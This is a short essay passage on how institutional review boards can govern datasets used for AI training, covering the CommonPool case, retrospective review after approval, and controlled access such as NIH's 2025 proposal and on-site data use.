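An institutional review board (IRB) approves a single project, but the data can remain in use after the project ends. No committee could have reviewed what every user did with the CommonPool dataset, though the dataset's auditors wanted IRBs to at least re-review datasets they had already approved. Removing names from a dataset can also put it outside an IRB's authority.

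In *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue that approval before a study has become a hurdle, and that committees should also examine studies afterwards. For training data, a board could ask a year after approval who received the files, which models contain them and whether anyone complained. This would reveal misuse that can't be predicted from an application form, but the board could not retrieve copies from people it doesn't know about.

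A board can prevent misuse better by controlling access from the start than by acting after release. In December 2025, the US National Institutes of Health proposed to define which research data it should share only under controlled access, and invited comments until March 2026 (NIH, 2025). A board can likewise require developers to use the data where it is held, as Foresight's researchers did, so that each new use needs a new application. This costs money and excludes some researchers who would have done useful work with a free download. For a public scrape that people have already copied, the board's only real chance to prevent misuse was before publication.
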